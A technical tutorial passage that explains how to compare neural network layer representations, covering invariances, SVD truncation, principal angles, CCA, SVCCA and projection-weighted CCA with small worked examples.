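# Comparing neural network representations: singular-vector subspaces, Euclidean distance, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

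## What does it mean to compare the representations of two neural networks?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives from the previous layer. For one input, a layer with d units produces d activations, which are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. This point is the layer's representation of the input. Comparing the representations of two networks means asking whether a layer from one network and a layer from the other arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

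Researchers compare the representations of two layers of one network, of two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and of artificial networks and recordings from brains. Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, cites a recent review that documented well over 30 methods for making such comparisons.

Two networks' outputs are easier to compare than their hidden activations. If two image classifiers both have an output for "cat", that output means the same thing in both, but hidden units have no such labels. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) call the comparison of outputs functional similarity and the comparison of inner activations representational similarity. When outputs differ, the activations in some layer must differ too, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But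 two networks with the same outputs may produce them through different activations.

### The representation matrix

A layer with d units produces d activations for each input. The activations for n inputs form the representation matrix X, which has one row per input and one column per unit. Row i is the position of input i in the layer's activation space, and column j contains unit j's responses to all n inputs.

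Some measures also require centring, which means subtracting each column's mean from its entries so that every unit averages zero over the n inputs. From here on, X stands for the centred matrix. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the same survey, point out that centring relies on the assumption that a constant offset in the activations is meaningless.

### Why the columns of two matrices do not match

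If two units in a hidden layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights (the factors that multiply the numbers passing between units), two columns of X swap but the network's output doesn't change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues changes of this kind. Which ones a network allows depends on its components. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 makes its column of X three times as large without changing the network's output. For a unit that applies tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about the origin, flipping the signs of the weights and bias flips the sign of its column and also leaves the output unchanged.

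A large language model can also keep the same outputs when the hidden state passed between its blocks is rotated. This is less obvious, because a rotation mixes units while a ReLU acts on each one separately. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) multiplied the hidden states of Llama 2 models by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and built the reverse rotation into the weights that read them. Between blocks, these models apply RMSNorm, which divides each list of activations by its length. Rotation doesn't change that length, so the next weights can still undo it. The researchers rotated the hidden states for compression, because this removes extreme activations that are hard to store in 4 bits. It also means that two copies of one language model with the same outputs can have hidden activations that look nothing alike column by column. Karasan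 (2026) notes in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that models with LayerNorm, an older step that also subtracts the mean across units, allow only rotations that leave the direction of that mean in place.

The freedom is widest where the next step is purely linear. If that step computes XW, replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network trained to read handwritten digits. All its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72. Cain interprets this as roughly 28% of neighbours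 changing, which is too high, because Jaccard overlap divides the shared neighbours by all neighbours on either list. An overlap of 0.72 corresponds to losing one or two neighbours out of ten.

Nothing forces two separate training runs to produce units with the same order, scale or direction. Two architectures may also have different numbers of units, so their matrices have different shapes and we can't subtract one from the other. Some measures can compare matrices of different shapes directly. For the others, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, suggest padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros, or shrinking the wider one with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

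### Invariance

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation doesn't alter the result. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of change that researchers commonly want a measure to be invariant to. In the table, P reorders columns, Q is orthogonal, M is any invertible matrix, c is a positive number and b is a fixed offset added to every row.

| Change | X becomes | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
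|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | XP | same | same |
| Rotation or reflection | XQ | same | same |
| Uniform scaling | cX | all multiplied by c | same |
| Translation | X plus b in each row | same | change |
| Invertible linear map | XM | change | change |
| Affine map | XM plus b in each row | change | change |

A measure with too little invariance assigns a distance to networks that compute the same thing, while one with too much gives a perfect score to networks that differ. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted to compare layers with no natural alignment, so they valued invariance to every affine map. The argument for this much invariance, which Cain's experiment illustrates, is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear change.

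In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a similarity measure should be invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to every invertible linear map. They prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps must give the same score to every representation in which the inputs' activations are linearly independent, because such a map can turn any of these representations into any other. They also argue that arbitrarily stretching the activations changes what a network goes on to learn, while rotating them does not, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most.

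The first objection is hard to answer when there are few inputs. Whether the second matters depends on the question. The scale of each direction is needed to understand how a layer organises its inputs, but not if the aim is only to find out what a linear read-out could extract from the layer. Even invariance to rotation can be wrong. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

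Karasan shows how a statistic can fail when it lacks an invariance it needs. One standard way to count the important directions in a representation is to shuffle each column separately and keep the directions whose variance is larger than in the shuffled data. Rotating the representation changes its columns, and therefore the shuffled data. In a control experiment, rotation left the variances in the real data exactly the same but changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages.

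### Scores and metrics

A similarity score is any number that increases as two representations become more alike. A metric is a distance that meets three conditions. First, it is zero only when the two representations are equal. This field relaxes that condition, so the distance can also be zero when the representations differ only by a change that the measure ignores. Second, it is symmetric, so the distance from X to Y equals the distance from Y to X. Third, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Z is never greater than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z.

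Linear regression is not symmetric, because the share of variance explained when predicting Y's columns from X's generally differs from the share explained when predicting X's from Y's. Other measures violate the triangle inequality. One example is the distance between two directions defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer pair is 1 apart, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. The angle itself satisfies the inequality, since 45° + 45° = 90°, and Williams and colleagues use angles in the same way to turn several existing scores into metrics.

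Of the 36 measures in Klabunde and colleagues' overview, only seven are metrics, one of them only for some choices of its inner similarity function. Being a metric matters when clustering hundreds of networks or plotting them in two dimensions, because the algorithms often assume that two networks close to a third are close to each other. It may not matter when ranking a few pairs of networks.

### Three objects to compare

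The same matrix X supports comparisons of three different objects.

Raghu and colleagues treat each unit as a vector of its responses to the n inputs, and a layer as the subspace spanned by those vectors, which contains every pattern their weighted sums can produce. Comparing subspaces takes into account which patterns a layer can express, but not which units express them or how strongly. Researchers often reduce the subspace to its leading singular vectors, the patterns that carry the most variance.

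Another option is to compare the paired configuration of points, where row i of both matrices must come from the same input. This comparison keeps each input's position relative to the others, but discards the orientation of the whole configuration if the measure ignores rotation.

The third is the unpaired distribution, the cloud of n points without a record of which input produced each one. It keeps where the activations lie and how they spread. Wasserstein distance compares two such clouds by the least movement needed to turn one into the other.

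*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) describes paired samples as draws from the joint distribution of the two representations, and unpaired samples as draws from their two separate distributions, where the two collections may differ in size. *The Shape of Data* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues, 2019) presents an early unpaired method that handles point clouds of different dimensions.

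Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that, without the pairs, all that remains in each space is the distances between points and the distribution of the points. If the data have a symmetry, even these cannot restore the pairs. For points spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation leaves both unchanged, so no method could tell the true matching from a rotated one. They prove that exact symmetries of this kind are rare, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can break them. However, certain training methods push representations towards such an even spread.

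### Two senses of "different base distributions"

People who worry that two networks have "different base distributions" may mean either of two things.

If the two networks received different inputs, row i of one matrix has nothing to do with row i of the other, and a paired comparison is impossible. The choice of inputs also matters when both networks receive the same ones. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested how well 27 representations of speech reproduce the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. They set out to measure the advantage of pretrained models over plain spectral features, which was 0.0545 on a correlation scale. Swapping some vowel categories for others, with their number fixed, changed that advantage by 0.146 on average, while going from five categories to 28 changed it by only 0.005. Vowels are a special case, chosen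 because the right answer is known in advance, but a measure's invariances don't protect against this problem, because researchers choose the inputs before there are any matrices to compare.

The other meaning is that the inputs are the same but the activations occupy different regions of space. One layer's points may stretch along the first axis and another's along the second, or one layer's points may be spread ten times as widely. Centring removes a difference in position but leaves differences in direction and spread. Unlike a difference in inputs, this kind of difference may result only from the choice of coordinates, as with the rotated copy of Llama 2.

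### Three small models

Three models with two units each, given the same four inputs, are enough to make these choices concrete.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−2, 1) |

Every column already sums to zero, so the matrices are centred. In each model the four points are the corners of a rectangle.

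Model B's activations are model A's rotated by 90°. B's first unit is A's second unit with the sign reversed, and B's second unit is A's first. A linear layer could compute the same outputs from either model's activations, using different weights for each. But every input has different activations in the two models, and the rectangle is wide in A and tall in B.

Model C is model A with the points for inputs 3 and 4 swapped, so both models have the same set of four points. Input 1 is nearer to input 3 than to input 4 in A, but nearer to input 4 in C. No weighted sum of C's two units reproduces A's second unit.

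Which of the two, B or C, is closer to A?

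## How do a few singular vectors summarise a representation?

A layer with 2,000 units has a representation matrix with 2,000 columns, many of which are nearly combinations of the others. The singular value decomposition (SVD) replaces the columns with a ranked list of patterns, and the first few often account for almost all the variance. For models A, B and C the list has only two patterns, but that is enough to show what a shortened list keeps and loses.

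### The decomposition, step by step

Let v be a list of d weights, one per unit, whose squares sum to 1. The product Xv is a weighted sum of the columns of X, so it contains one number per input. These numbers are the responses of a hypothetical unit whose inputs are the real units, weighted by v.

The first right singular vector, v₁, is the set of weights of length 1 that makes Xv as long as possible, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. The length of Xv₁ is the first singular value, s₁, and dividing Xv₁ by s₁ gives the first left singular vector, u₁, a pattern of length 1. Repeating the search among weights perpendicular to those already found gives v₂, s₂ and u₂, then v₃, s₃ and u₃, until no variance is left. The patterns u₁, u₂ and so on are also perpendicular to each other.

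With the u's as the columns of U, the singular values on the diagonal of S and the v's as the columns of V, the result is

X = U S Vᵀ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For a centred matrix, the singular value decomposition is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XᵀX/(n − 1), the vectors that the matrix stretches without turning. These are the v's, and the variance along vᵢ is sᵢ²/(n − 1). Pattern i's share of the total variance is therefore sᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Kornblith and colleagues also use the fact that the u's are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the n-by-n matrix of inner products between inputs, and that the squared singular values are its eigenvalues.

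In model A, the two columns are perpendicular and have lengths 4 and 2, so we can read the decomposition directly from them. The decompositions for the other two models are just as easy to find.

| Model | Singular values | Left vectors (over inputs) | Right vectors (over units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| B | 4, 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) |
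| C | 4, 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

In all three models, the leading pattern separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, and it accounts for 80% (16/20) of the variance.

### Patterns over inputs and weights over units

A left singular vector has n entries, one per input. If two models received the same inputs in the same order, entry 3 refers to input 3 in both, so their left vectors lie in the same n-dimensional space even when one model has 500 units and the other 2,000. A right singular vector has d entries, one per unit, and the units of two networks don't correspond to each other.

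In the table, B is A rotated, so they have the same left singular vectors and singular values but different right vectors. A and C have identical right vectors, so comparing right vectors would wrongly put C closer to A than B is. Any rotation or reflection Q changes only V, because XQ = U S (QᵀV)ᵀ.

The columns of U are still ambiguous in sign, because flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves their product unchanged. Software may return either version, so subtracting one left vector from another can give a large difference even when the two differ only in sign.

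Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to define the rows for a convolutional layer, which applies the same filters at every position of an image. For comparisons of the same layer in two networks, each position in each image can be a separate row, because the positions correspond. The left vectors are then patterns over image positions. Positions in different layers generally don't correspond, so for comparisons between layers, each image is one row and every combination of filter and position is a separate unit. The left vectors are then patterns over whole images.

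### The best approximation with k patterns

Keeping only the first k terms of the sum gives a simpler matrix, Xₖ. The Eckart–Young theorem (1936) shows that no matrix of rank k or less (one whose columns are all combinations of at most k patterns) has a smaller sum of squared differences from X. For Xₖ, this sum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

For model A with k = 1, the approximation moves inputs 1 and 2 to the point (2, 0) and inputs 3 and 4 to (−2, 0). The squared error is 2² = 4, out of a total of 20.

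The first k left singular vectors form the leading basis. They are used as a summary because, by the theorem, no other k patterns account for more of the variance in the activations. Other patterns could still matter more to the network's output, since the theorem depends only on the matrix X, not on the next layer's weights.

Experiments suggest that a few directions can also be enough to preserve a network's output. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and restricted a layer of 512 units to 25 directions. Accuracy stayed nearly the same without any retraining. Keeping individual units instead, chosen at random or for their high activations, required many more of them to reach the same accuracy. In a smaller network trained on a toy regression task, 30 directions of a 200-unit layer nearly reproduced the output. However,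 Raghu and colleagues chose the directions with SVCCA, which also looks for agreement with a second network, so the experiments don't separately test the directions with the largest variance.

### Choosing k

The usual rule is to fix a share of the variance and keep the fewest vectors that reach it. Raghu and colleagues used 99%, and later work has largely done the same. The rule is partly motivated by numerical stability. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, point out that canonical correlation analysis becomes unreliable on raw high-dimensional activations because it depends on covariance estimates that are sensitive to small errors. A variance threshold also avoids the fault Karasan found in the column-shuffling method, since rotating a representation doesn't change its singular values.

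The 99% threshold in *SVCCA* is ambiguous. The main text refers to variance, which means squared singular values, but the formula in the appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. The two rules can give very different results. Suppose a layer has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1. The squares add up to 101, and the first vector contributes 100 of that, just over 99% of the variance. Without squaring, the total is 20, so the first vector accounts for only half of it, and reaching 99% takes 99 vectors. Anyone reproducing a published score needs to know which rule the code used.

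Lin and colleagues tested thresholds of 95%, 97%, 99% and 99.5% on a ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, while measuring how its layers respond when an image is rotated, shifted or resized. The trends across depth were qualitatively the same at all four thresholds. This is reassuring but narrow evidence that the choice of threshold matters little, since all four are high and the scores could still differ when the trends are the same. The rows of their matrices are also positions in the image, so their left singular vectors are spatial patterns rather than patterns over inputs.

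Kornblith and colleagues varied the threshold in a setting closer to the one here. They compared convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights and checked whether SVCCA matched each layer to its counterpart. It mostly failed at a threshold of 99%, and none of the other thresholds they tried revealed the layer structure either. A result can therefore be wrong even if it holds across thresholds. Their finding has shifted practice towards linear CKA, although SVCCA is still used as a secondary check. For example, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which examines whether networks lose the data they are made to forget, reports both.

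### When the vectors turn and the subspace stays

Activations change slightly when the inputs are resampled, noise is added or the network trains for a few more steps. How much the leading basis changes in response depends on the gaps between singular values.

Model A shows why if we double the activations of its second unit, which turns the rectangle into a square. Both columns then have length 4, both singular values are 4, and the activations vary equally in every direction. Stretching the square slightly along the first unit's axis makes the leading pattern (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. Stretching it along the second unit's axis instead gives (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which is perpendicular to the first pattern. Stretching it along its diagonal gives (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2, which contrasts input 1 with input 4 and gives the other inputs no weight. A researcher who tried to interpret the "top component" would describe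 nearly identical data in three different ways, even though the plane that contains all three patterns stays the same.

Davis and Kahan put a limit on this kind of movement in 1970. A convenient modern form of their theorem appears in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025). Write K for XXᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and K′ for the same matrix after a disturbance. If θ is the largest principal angle between the spans of their top k eigenvectors, then

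sin θ ≤ 2‖K′ − K‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where ‖K′ − K‖ is the most by which the difference matrix can lengthen a vector of length 1. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) offers a helpful reading: the numerator is the amount of noise and the gap is the strength of the signal.

The original theorem required a gap between an eigenvalue of one matrix and an eigenvalue of the other. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) requires only a gap within the undisturbed matrix. A short proof in *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022) shows where the factor of 2 comes from. If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the bound holds automatically, because a sine can't exceed 1. Otherwise the disturbance is smaller than half the gap. No eigenvalue can move further than the size of the disturbance, so at least half the gap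 remains, and dividing by half the gap instead of the whole gap doubles the bound.

For the original model A, the eigenvalues of K are 16, 4, 0 and 0. With k = 1 the gap is 12, so a disturbance of size 1 can turn the leading vector by at most about 10°. In the square version the eigenvalues are 16, 16, 0 and 0. The gap for k = 1 is zero, so the bound doesn't limit how far the leading vector can turn. For k = 2 the gap is 16, and the same disturbance can tilt the plane by at most about 7°. These are worst cases, so the turn can be small even when the gap is small. Wedin's theorem gives similar guarantees for the singular vectors of X itself, and Yu, Wang and Samworth also extend their version to rectangular matrices.

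It is therefore safer to compare the subspaces spanned by the two leading bases than to match u₁ with u₁ and u₂ with u₂. A standard setting for this is the Grassmann manifold, in which each point is a whole subspace. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Grassmannian Learning* that rotating the basis vectors within a subspace does not change the point.

Comparing spans doesn't help if k separates two nearly equal singular values, because a slight disturbance can then swap a retained pattern for a discarded one and change the subspace. A variance threshold can put k there because it ignores the gaps between singular values. If the values on either side of the cut are close, it is worth repeating the comparison with a slightly different k.

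### What the discarded directions hold

Raghu and colleagues regard many low-variance directions as mostly noise. To show why this matters, they compare a hypothetical 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain its 50 directions. The other 150 directions are noise in one layer and useful in the other. Canonical correlation analysis finds 50 perfect correlations in both comparisons. Applying the SVD first can tell the cases apart, but only if the noise has low variance and the useful directions don't.

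Some evidence suggests that networks agree mainly on the directions with large singular values. Kornblith and colleagues took the left singular vectors of one CIFAR-10 network and multiplied them by the inner-product matrix of another, trained from different starting weights. Vectors with large singular values roughly kept their direction and were stretched by a similar amount, but the rest did not behave this way. In the last layer before the classifier, which has 64 units, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A direction that two networks don't share may be noise, but it may also hold something that only one of them learned, which is often what a comparison is supposed to find.

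Models A and C are an extreme case. They share the pattern with 80% of the variance and differ only in the remaining 20%. If we keep only one vector from each model, A, B and C become indistinguishable. The pattern discarded from A carries information, since it separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. The next layer can amplify it as much as needed by applying a large weight to the second unit.

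Truncation also gives up an invariance. Replacing X with XM, for any invertible matrix M, doesn't change the full span of the columns, but it can change the leading part of the span by changing which patterns have the most variance. For example, multiplying model A's second unit by 4, which the next layer's weights can undo, gives its column length 8 and makes (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 the leading pattern. With k = 1, model A is then at 90° to a rescaled copy of itself and at 0° to model C, which organises the inputs differently. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change the leading part of the span, since neither changes the order of the singular values or their shares of the variance.

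Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is invariant to affine maps only when the retained subspace stays the same, although Raghu and colleagues present it as invariant without that condition. The problem is already visible in the original experiments, where SVCCA similarity across a batch normalisation layer fell slightly below 1. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, which should not affect an invariant measure. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, isolated the effect on synthetic features by multiplying each unit by its own factor. Ordinary canonical correlation analysis still gave a mean correlation of 1, up to rounding error, while SVCCA with a 99% threshold gave between 0.97 and 0.99.

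## How is the distance between two subspaces measured, and how does it relate to canonical correlation?

The leading bases of two models span two subspaces of the same n-dimensional space, because every basis vector is a pattern over the same n inputs. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k angles between them, called principal angles, so two lines through the origin have one and two planes have two. For centred data, the cosines of these angles are the correlations found by canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s.

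### Principal angles

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a pattern of length 1 in one subspace and a pattern of length 1 in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only patterns perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, describe the standard way to find all the angles at once. The two leading bases form the columns of U_X and U_Y, and each entry of the matrix U_XᵀU_Y is the inner product of one pattern from X with one from Y. The singular values of this matrix are the cosines of the principal angles. This works because any pattern of length 1 in X's subspace can be written as U_X a, where a is a unit vector of weights, and any such pattern in Y's subspace as U_Y b. Their inner product is aᵀ(U_XᵀU_Y)b, whose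 largest possible value is the top singular value.

These singular values depend only on the two subspaces, so the angles avoid the ambiguities of sign and order that affect individual singular vectors.

Models A and B have the same left singular vectors, so U_AᵀU_B is the identity matrix and both angles are 0°. Models A and C share their leading pattern, but their second patterns are perpendicular to each other and to the shared one. U_AᵀU_C therefore has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the angles are 0° and 90°.

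Within one network, the same calculation also works for directions over units, because both subspaces use the same units. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a Llama model reasoning about cyclic concepts. The researchers located the subspaces that carry a given variable in different tasks and averaged the cosines of the angles between them. Around layers 16 to 20, the subspaces for the answer overlapped far more than random 16-dimensional subspaces did, based on 1,000 random pairs.

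### From angles to a distance

The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path from one subspace to the other on the Grassmann manifold, and the chordal distance replaces each angle with its sine:

geodesic distance = √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²)

chordal distance = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ)

With angles in radians, the geodesic distance between A and C is π/2 ≈ 1.57, and the chordal distance is 1. Both distances between A and B are 0. The two measures nearly agree for small angles, but the chordal distance levels off as an angle approaches 90°. Widening a single angle from 60° to 90° adds 0.52 to the geodesic distance but only 0.13 to the chordal distance.

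Ye and Lim list seven other distances. Some use only the largest angle. Others multiply the cosines together, so a single perpendicular direction makes the distance as large as it can be, however well the other directions agree. The Martin distance, for example, is infinite between A and C, even though they share the pattern that accounts for 80% of the variance. All these distances are functions of the principal angles, as any distance must be if it stays the same when both subspaces rotate together.

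A variance threshold usually keeps different numbers of vectors from two layers, say k from one and a larger number l from the other, so there are only k principal angles. Ye and Lim prove that applying the geodesic formula to those k angles gives the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest k-dimensional subspace inside the larger one. This equals the distance from the larger subspace to the nearest l-dimensional subspace that contains the smaller one.

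This distance is zero whenever one subspace contains the other, so it is not a metric. It also breaks the triangle inequality. The line through (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 lies in both A's plane and C's plane, so its distance to each is 0, but the distance between the two planes is not 0.

To get a metric, Ye and Lim add a 90° angle for each dimension the smaller subspace lacks, so the chordal distance becomes √(l − k + sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ). The added term, l − k, dominates when the dimensions are very unequal. If one layer keeps 10 vectors and the other 200, this term alone makes the distance at least √190 ≈ 13.8, while the ten actual angles could contribute at most √10 ≈ 3.2 by themselves. The version without the added term is better for testing whether a large layer contains everything in a small one, while the metric is better for testing whether two layers contain the same patterns.

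### Why the cosines are canonical correlations

CCA finds weights w and v that maximize the correlation between the weighted sums Xw and Yv. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The correlation between two patterns is the cosine of the angle between them after subtracting their means. If X and Y are centred, Xw and Yv already have mean zero, so no subtraction is needed. Varying w produces every pattern in the span of X's columns, and varying v does the same for Y. Finding the highest correlation is therefore the same as finding the smallest angle between the two spans. For these patterns, being uncorrelated is also the same as being perpendicular, so the two searches match at every step and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026)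 credits this result to Björck and Golub (1973).

Centring is essential. ReLU activations are never negative, so the columns of an uncentred layer tend to make small angles with the constant pattern (1, 1, …, 1). Two such layers can have a small first principal angle even if their activations are unrelated.

Qian, Expert and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning*, give a numerically stable algorithm. For centred matrices it amounts to CCA in three steps:

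1. Find an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length 1) for the column span of each matrix. Call the bases Q_X and Q_Y.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of Q_XᵀQ_Y.
3. Read off the singular values ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, which are the canonical correlations.

Researchers then reduce the list of correlations to one number. Klabunde and colleagues name two standard choices, the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation, also known as Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination. Since sin²θ = 1 − cos²θ, the mean squared correlation can be written in terms of the chordal distance d between two k-dimensional subspaces, as 1 − d²/k. Both summaries give 1 for A and B, whose correlations are 1 and 1, and 0.5 for A and C, whose correlations are 1 and 0.

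None of these quantities depends on how much variance each pattern explains. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), which uses principal angles to compare sets of forecasts from physical and AI models, notes that the angles ignore both the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and any ordering of the vectors. Most later work on CCA for neural networks tries to restore this information.

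### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Before 2017, researchers had used CCA to compare modelled with measured brain activity and to train multilingual word embeddings. Raghu and colleagues then applied it to the layers of neural networks. Their method, SVCCA, reduces each representation to its leading singular directions and averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced representations. Because the left singular vectors are orthonormal, the SVCCA score is the average cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces they span.

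They used it to follow networks through training on CIFAR-10, comparing each layer at successive moments with the layers of the finished network. In both a convolutional network and a residual network (one with shortcuts that carry activations past some layers), the layers nearest the input settled first, except for the very top layers. This led to Freeze Training, which stops updating the lower layers early. In a ten-layer network, for example, layer 3 would freeze after 30% of the training time. Freezing saved computation and, averaged over ten runs, improved accuracy on unseen images.

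Another experiment compared each layer of an ImageNet classifier with the network's outputs for "firetruck" and four dog breeds. Similarity to the firetruck output rose earlier in the network than similarity to the dog breed outputs. For breeds that look alike, similarity changed across the layers in almost the same way.

A year later, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that a plain average of the correlations gives too much weight to directions that don't matter. In image classifiers and recurrent language models, many correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing after performance had levelled off. They compared the 100 directions that changed least between an early checkpoint and the middle of training with the 100 that changed most. The stable directions remained correlated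 with the layer for the rest of training, while the unstable ones quickly lost their correlation.

Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, keeps all the correlations but weights them. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical pattern in X's span, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be column j of X. Then

αᵢ = |hᵢᵀx₁| + |hᵢᵀx₂| + … + |hᵢᵀx_d|

score = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

For A and C, the weights from A are 4 and 2 and the correlations are 1 and 0, so the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. The weights come from only one layer, so swapping the layers can change the result. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns the score into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. For A and C, that share is 0.8.

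Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers with 200 units and 2,000 data points, in which some dimensions were shared and the rest were noise. As the proportion of noise dimensions grew, the plain average fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and the projection-weighted score stayed largely stable. But the noise had a smaller magnitude than the signal, which is the situation the weighting is designed for, so the test doesn't show how well the weighting works when the noise is large or the signal is weak.

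With this tool, they compared groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either the correct labels or one fixed set of shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no closer to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained with various learning rates, the distances formed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate. An unrelated measurement, how well each network withstood the deletion of its filters, had produced almost the same clusters.

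Wider networks also ended up more alike. Across groups of different widths, the distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance could predict accuracy without a validation set. This experiment isn't enough to support that conclusion, because width varied between the groups and could have affected both distance and accuracy. The correlation doesn't show that distance predicts accuracy among networks of the same size.

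### When units outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps can't distinguish representations once there are enough units. To see why, suppose X and Y each have n linearly independent rows and p columns, with p at least n. Adding p − n rows to X that are perpendicular to its existing rows and linearly independent of each other gives a square invertible matrix X′, and doing the same to Y gives Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XM = Y. A measure invariant to all invertible linear maps must therefore treat X and Y as the same representation.

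The columns of such a matrix span the whole space of patterns. Two subspaces that both fill this space are identical, so every principal angle between them is 0° and every canonical correlation is 1. Centring lowers the limit by one, because patterns with mean zero lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions.

Suppose models A and C each gain a third unit, with activations 0.01 × (1, −1, −1, 1) in A and 0.01 × (1, −1, 1, −1) in C. Although these activations are only a hundredth the size of those in the second unit, both models now span all three dimensions available to centred patterns over four inputs, so the mean canonical correlation rises from 0.5 to 1.

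The problem starts before either layer has as many units as there are inputs. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) notes that if two sets of variables together have more dimensions than there are samples, the number of correlations that always equal 1 is the excess. Centring the data adds one more. This already affects the original A and C. Centring the data for four inputs leaves a three-dimensional space, where two planes must share a line, so any two models with two independent units would have one correlation of 1 and a mean of at least 0.5.

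SVCCA reduces this problem by cutting the number of dimensions before computing correlations, but it still needs enough inputs. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant to compare attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. The variant transforms each correlation into a value that grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, caps that value to keep it finite, and adds up the results instead of averaging the correlations. This emphasises strong agreement between heads, but it would also give the most weight to any perfect correlations caused by having too few inputs.

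### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues tested several other measures with the layer-matching check that SVCCA mostly failed. In this check, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart in a network trained from different starting weights. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure matched layers correctly. They also ran the check on ten Transformer encoders with 12 sublayers each, trained to translate English into German, taking activations at four points within a sublayer.

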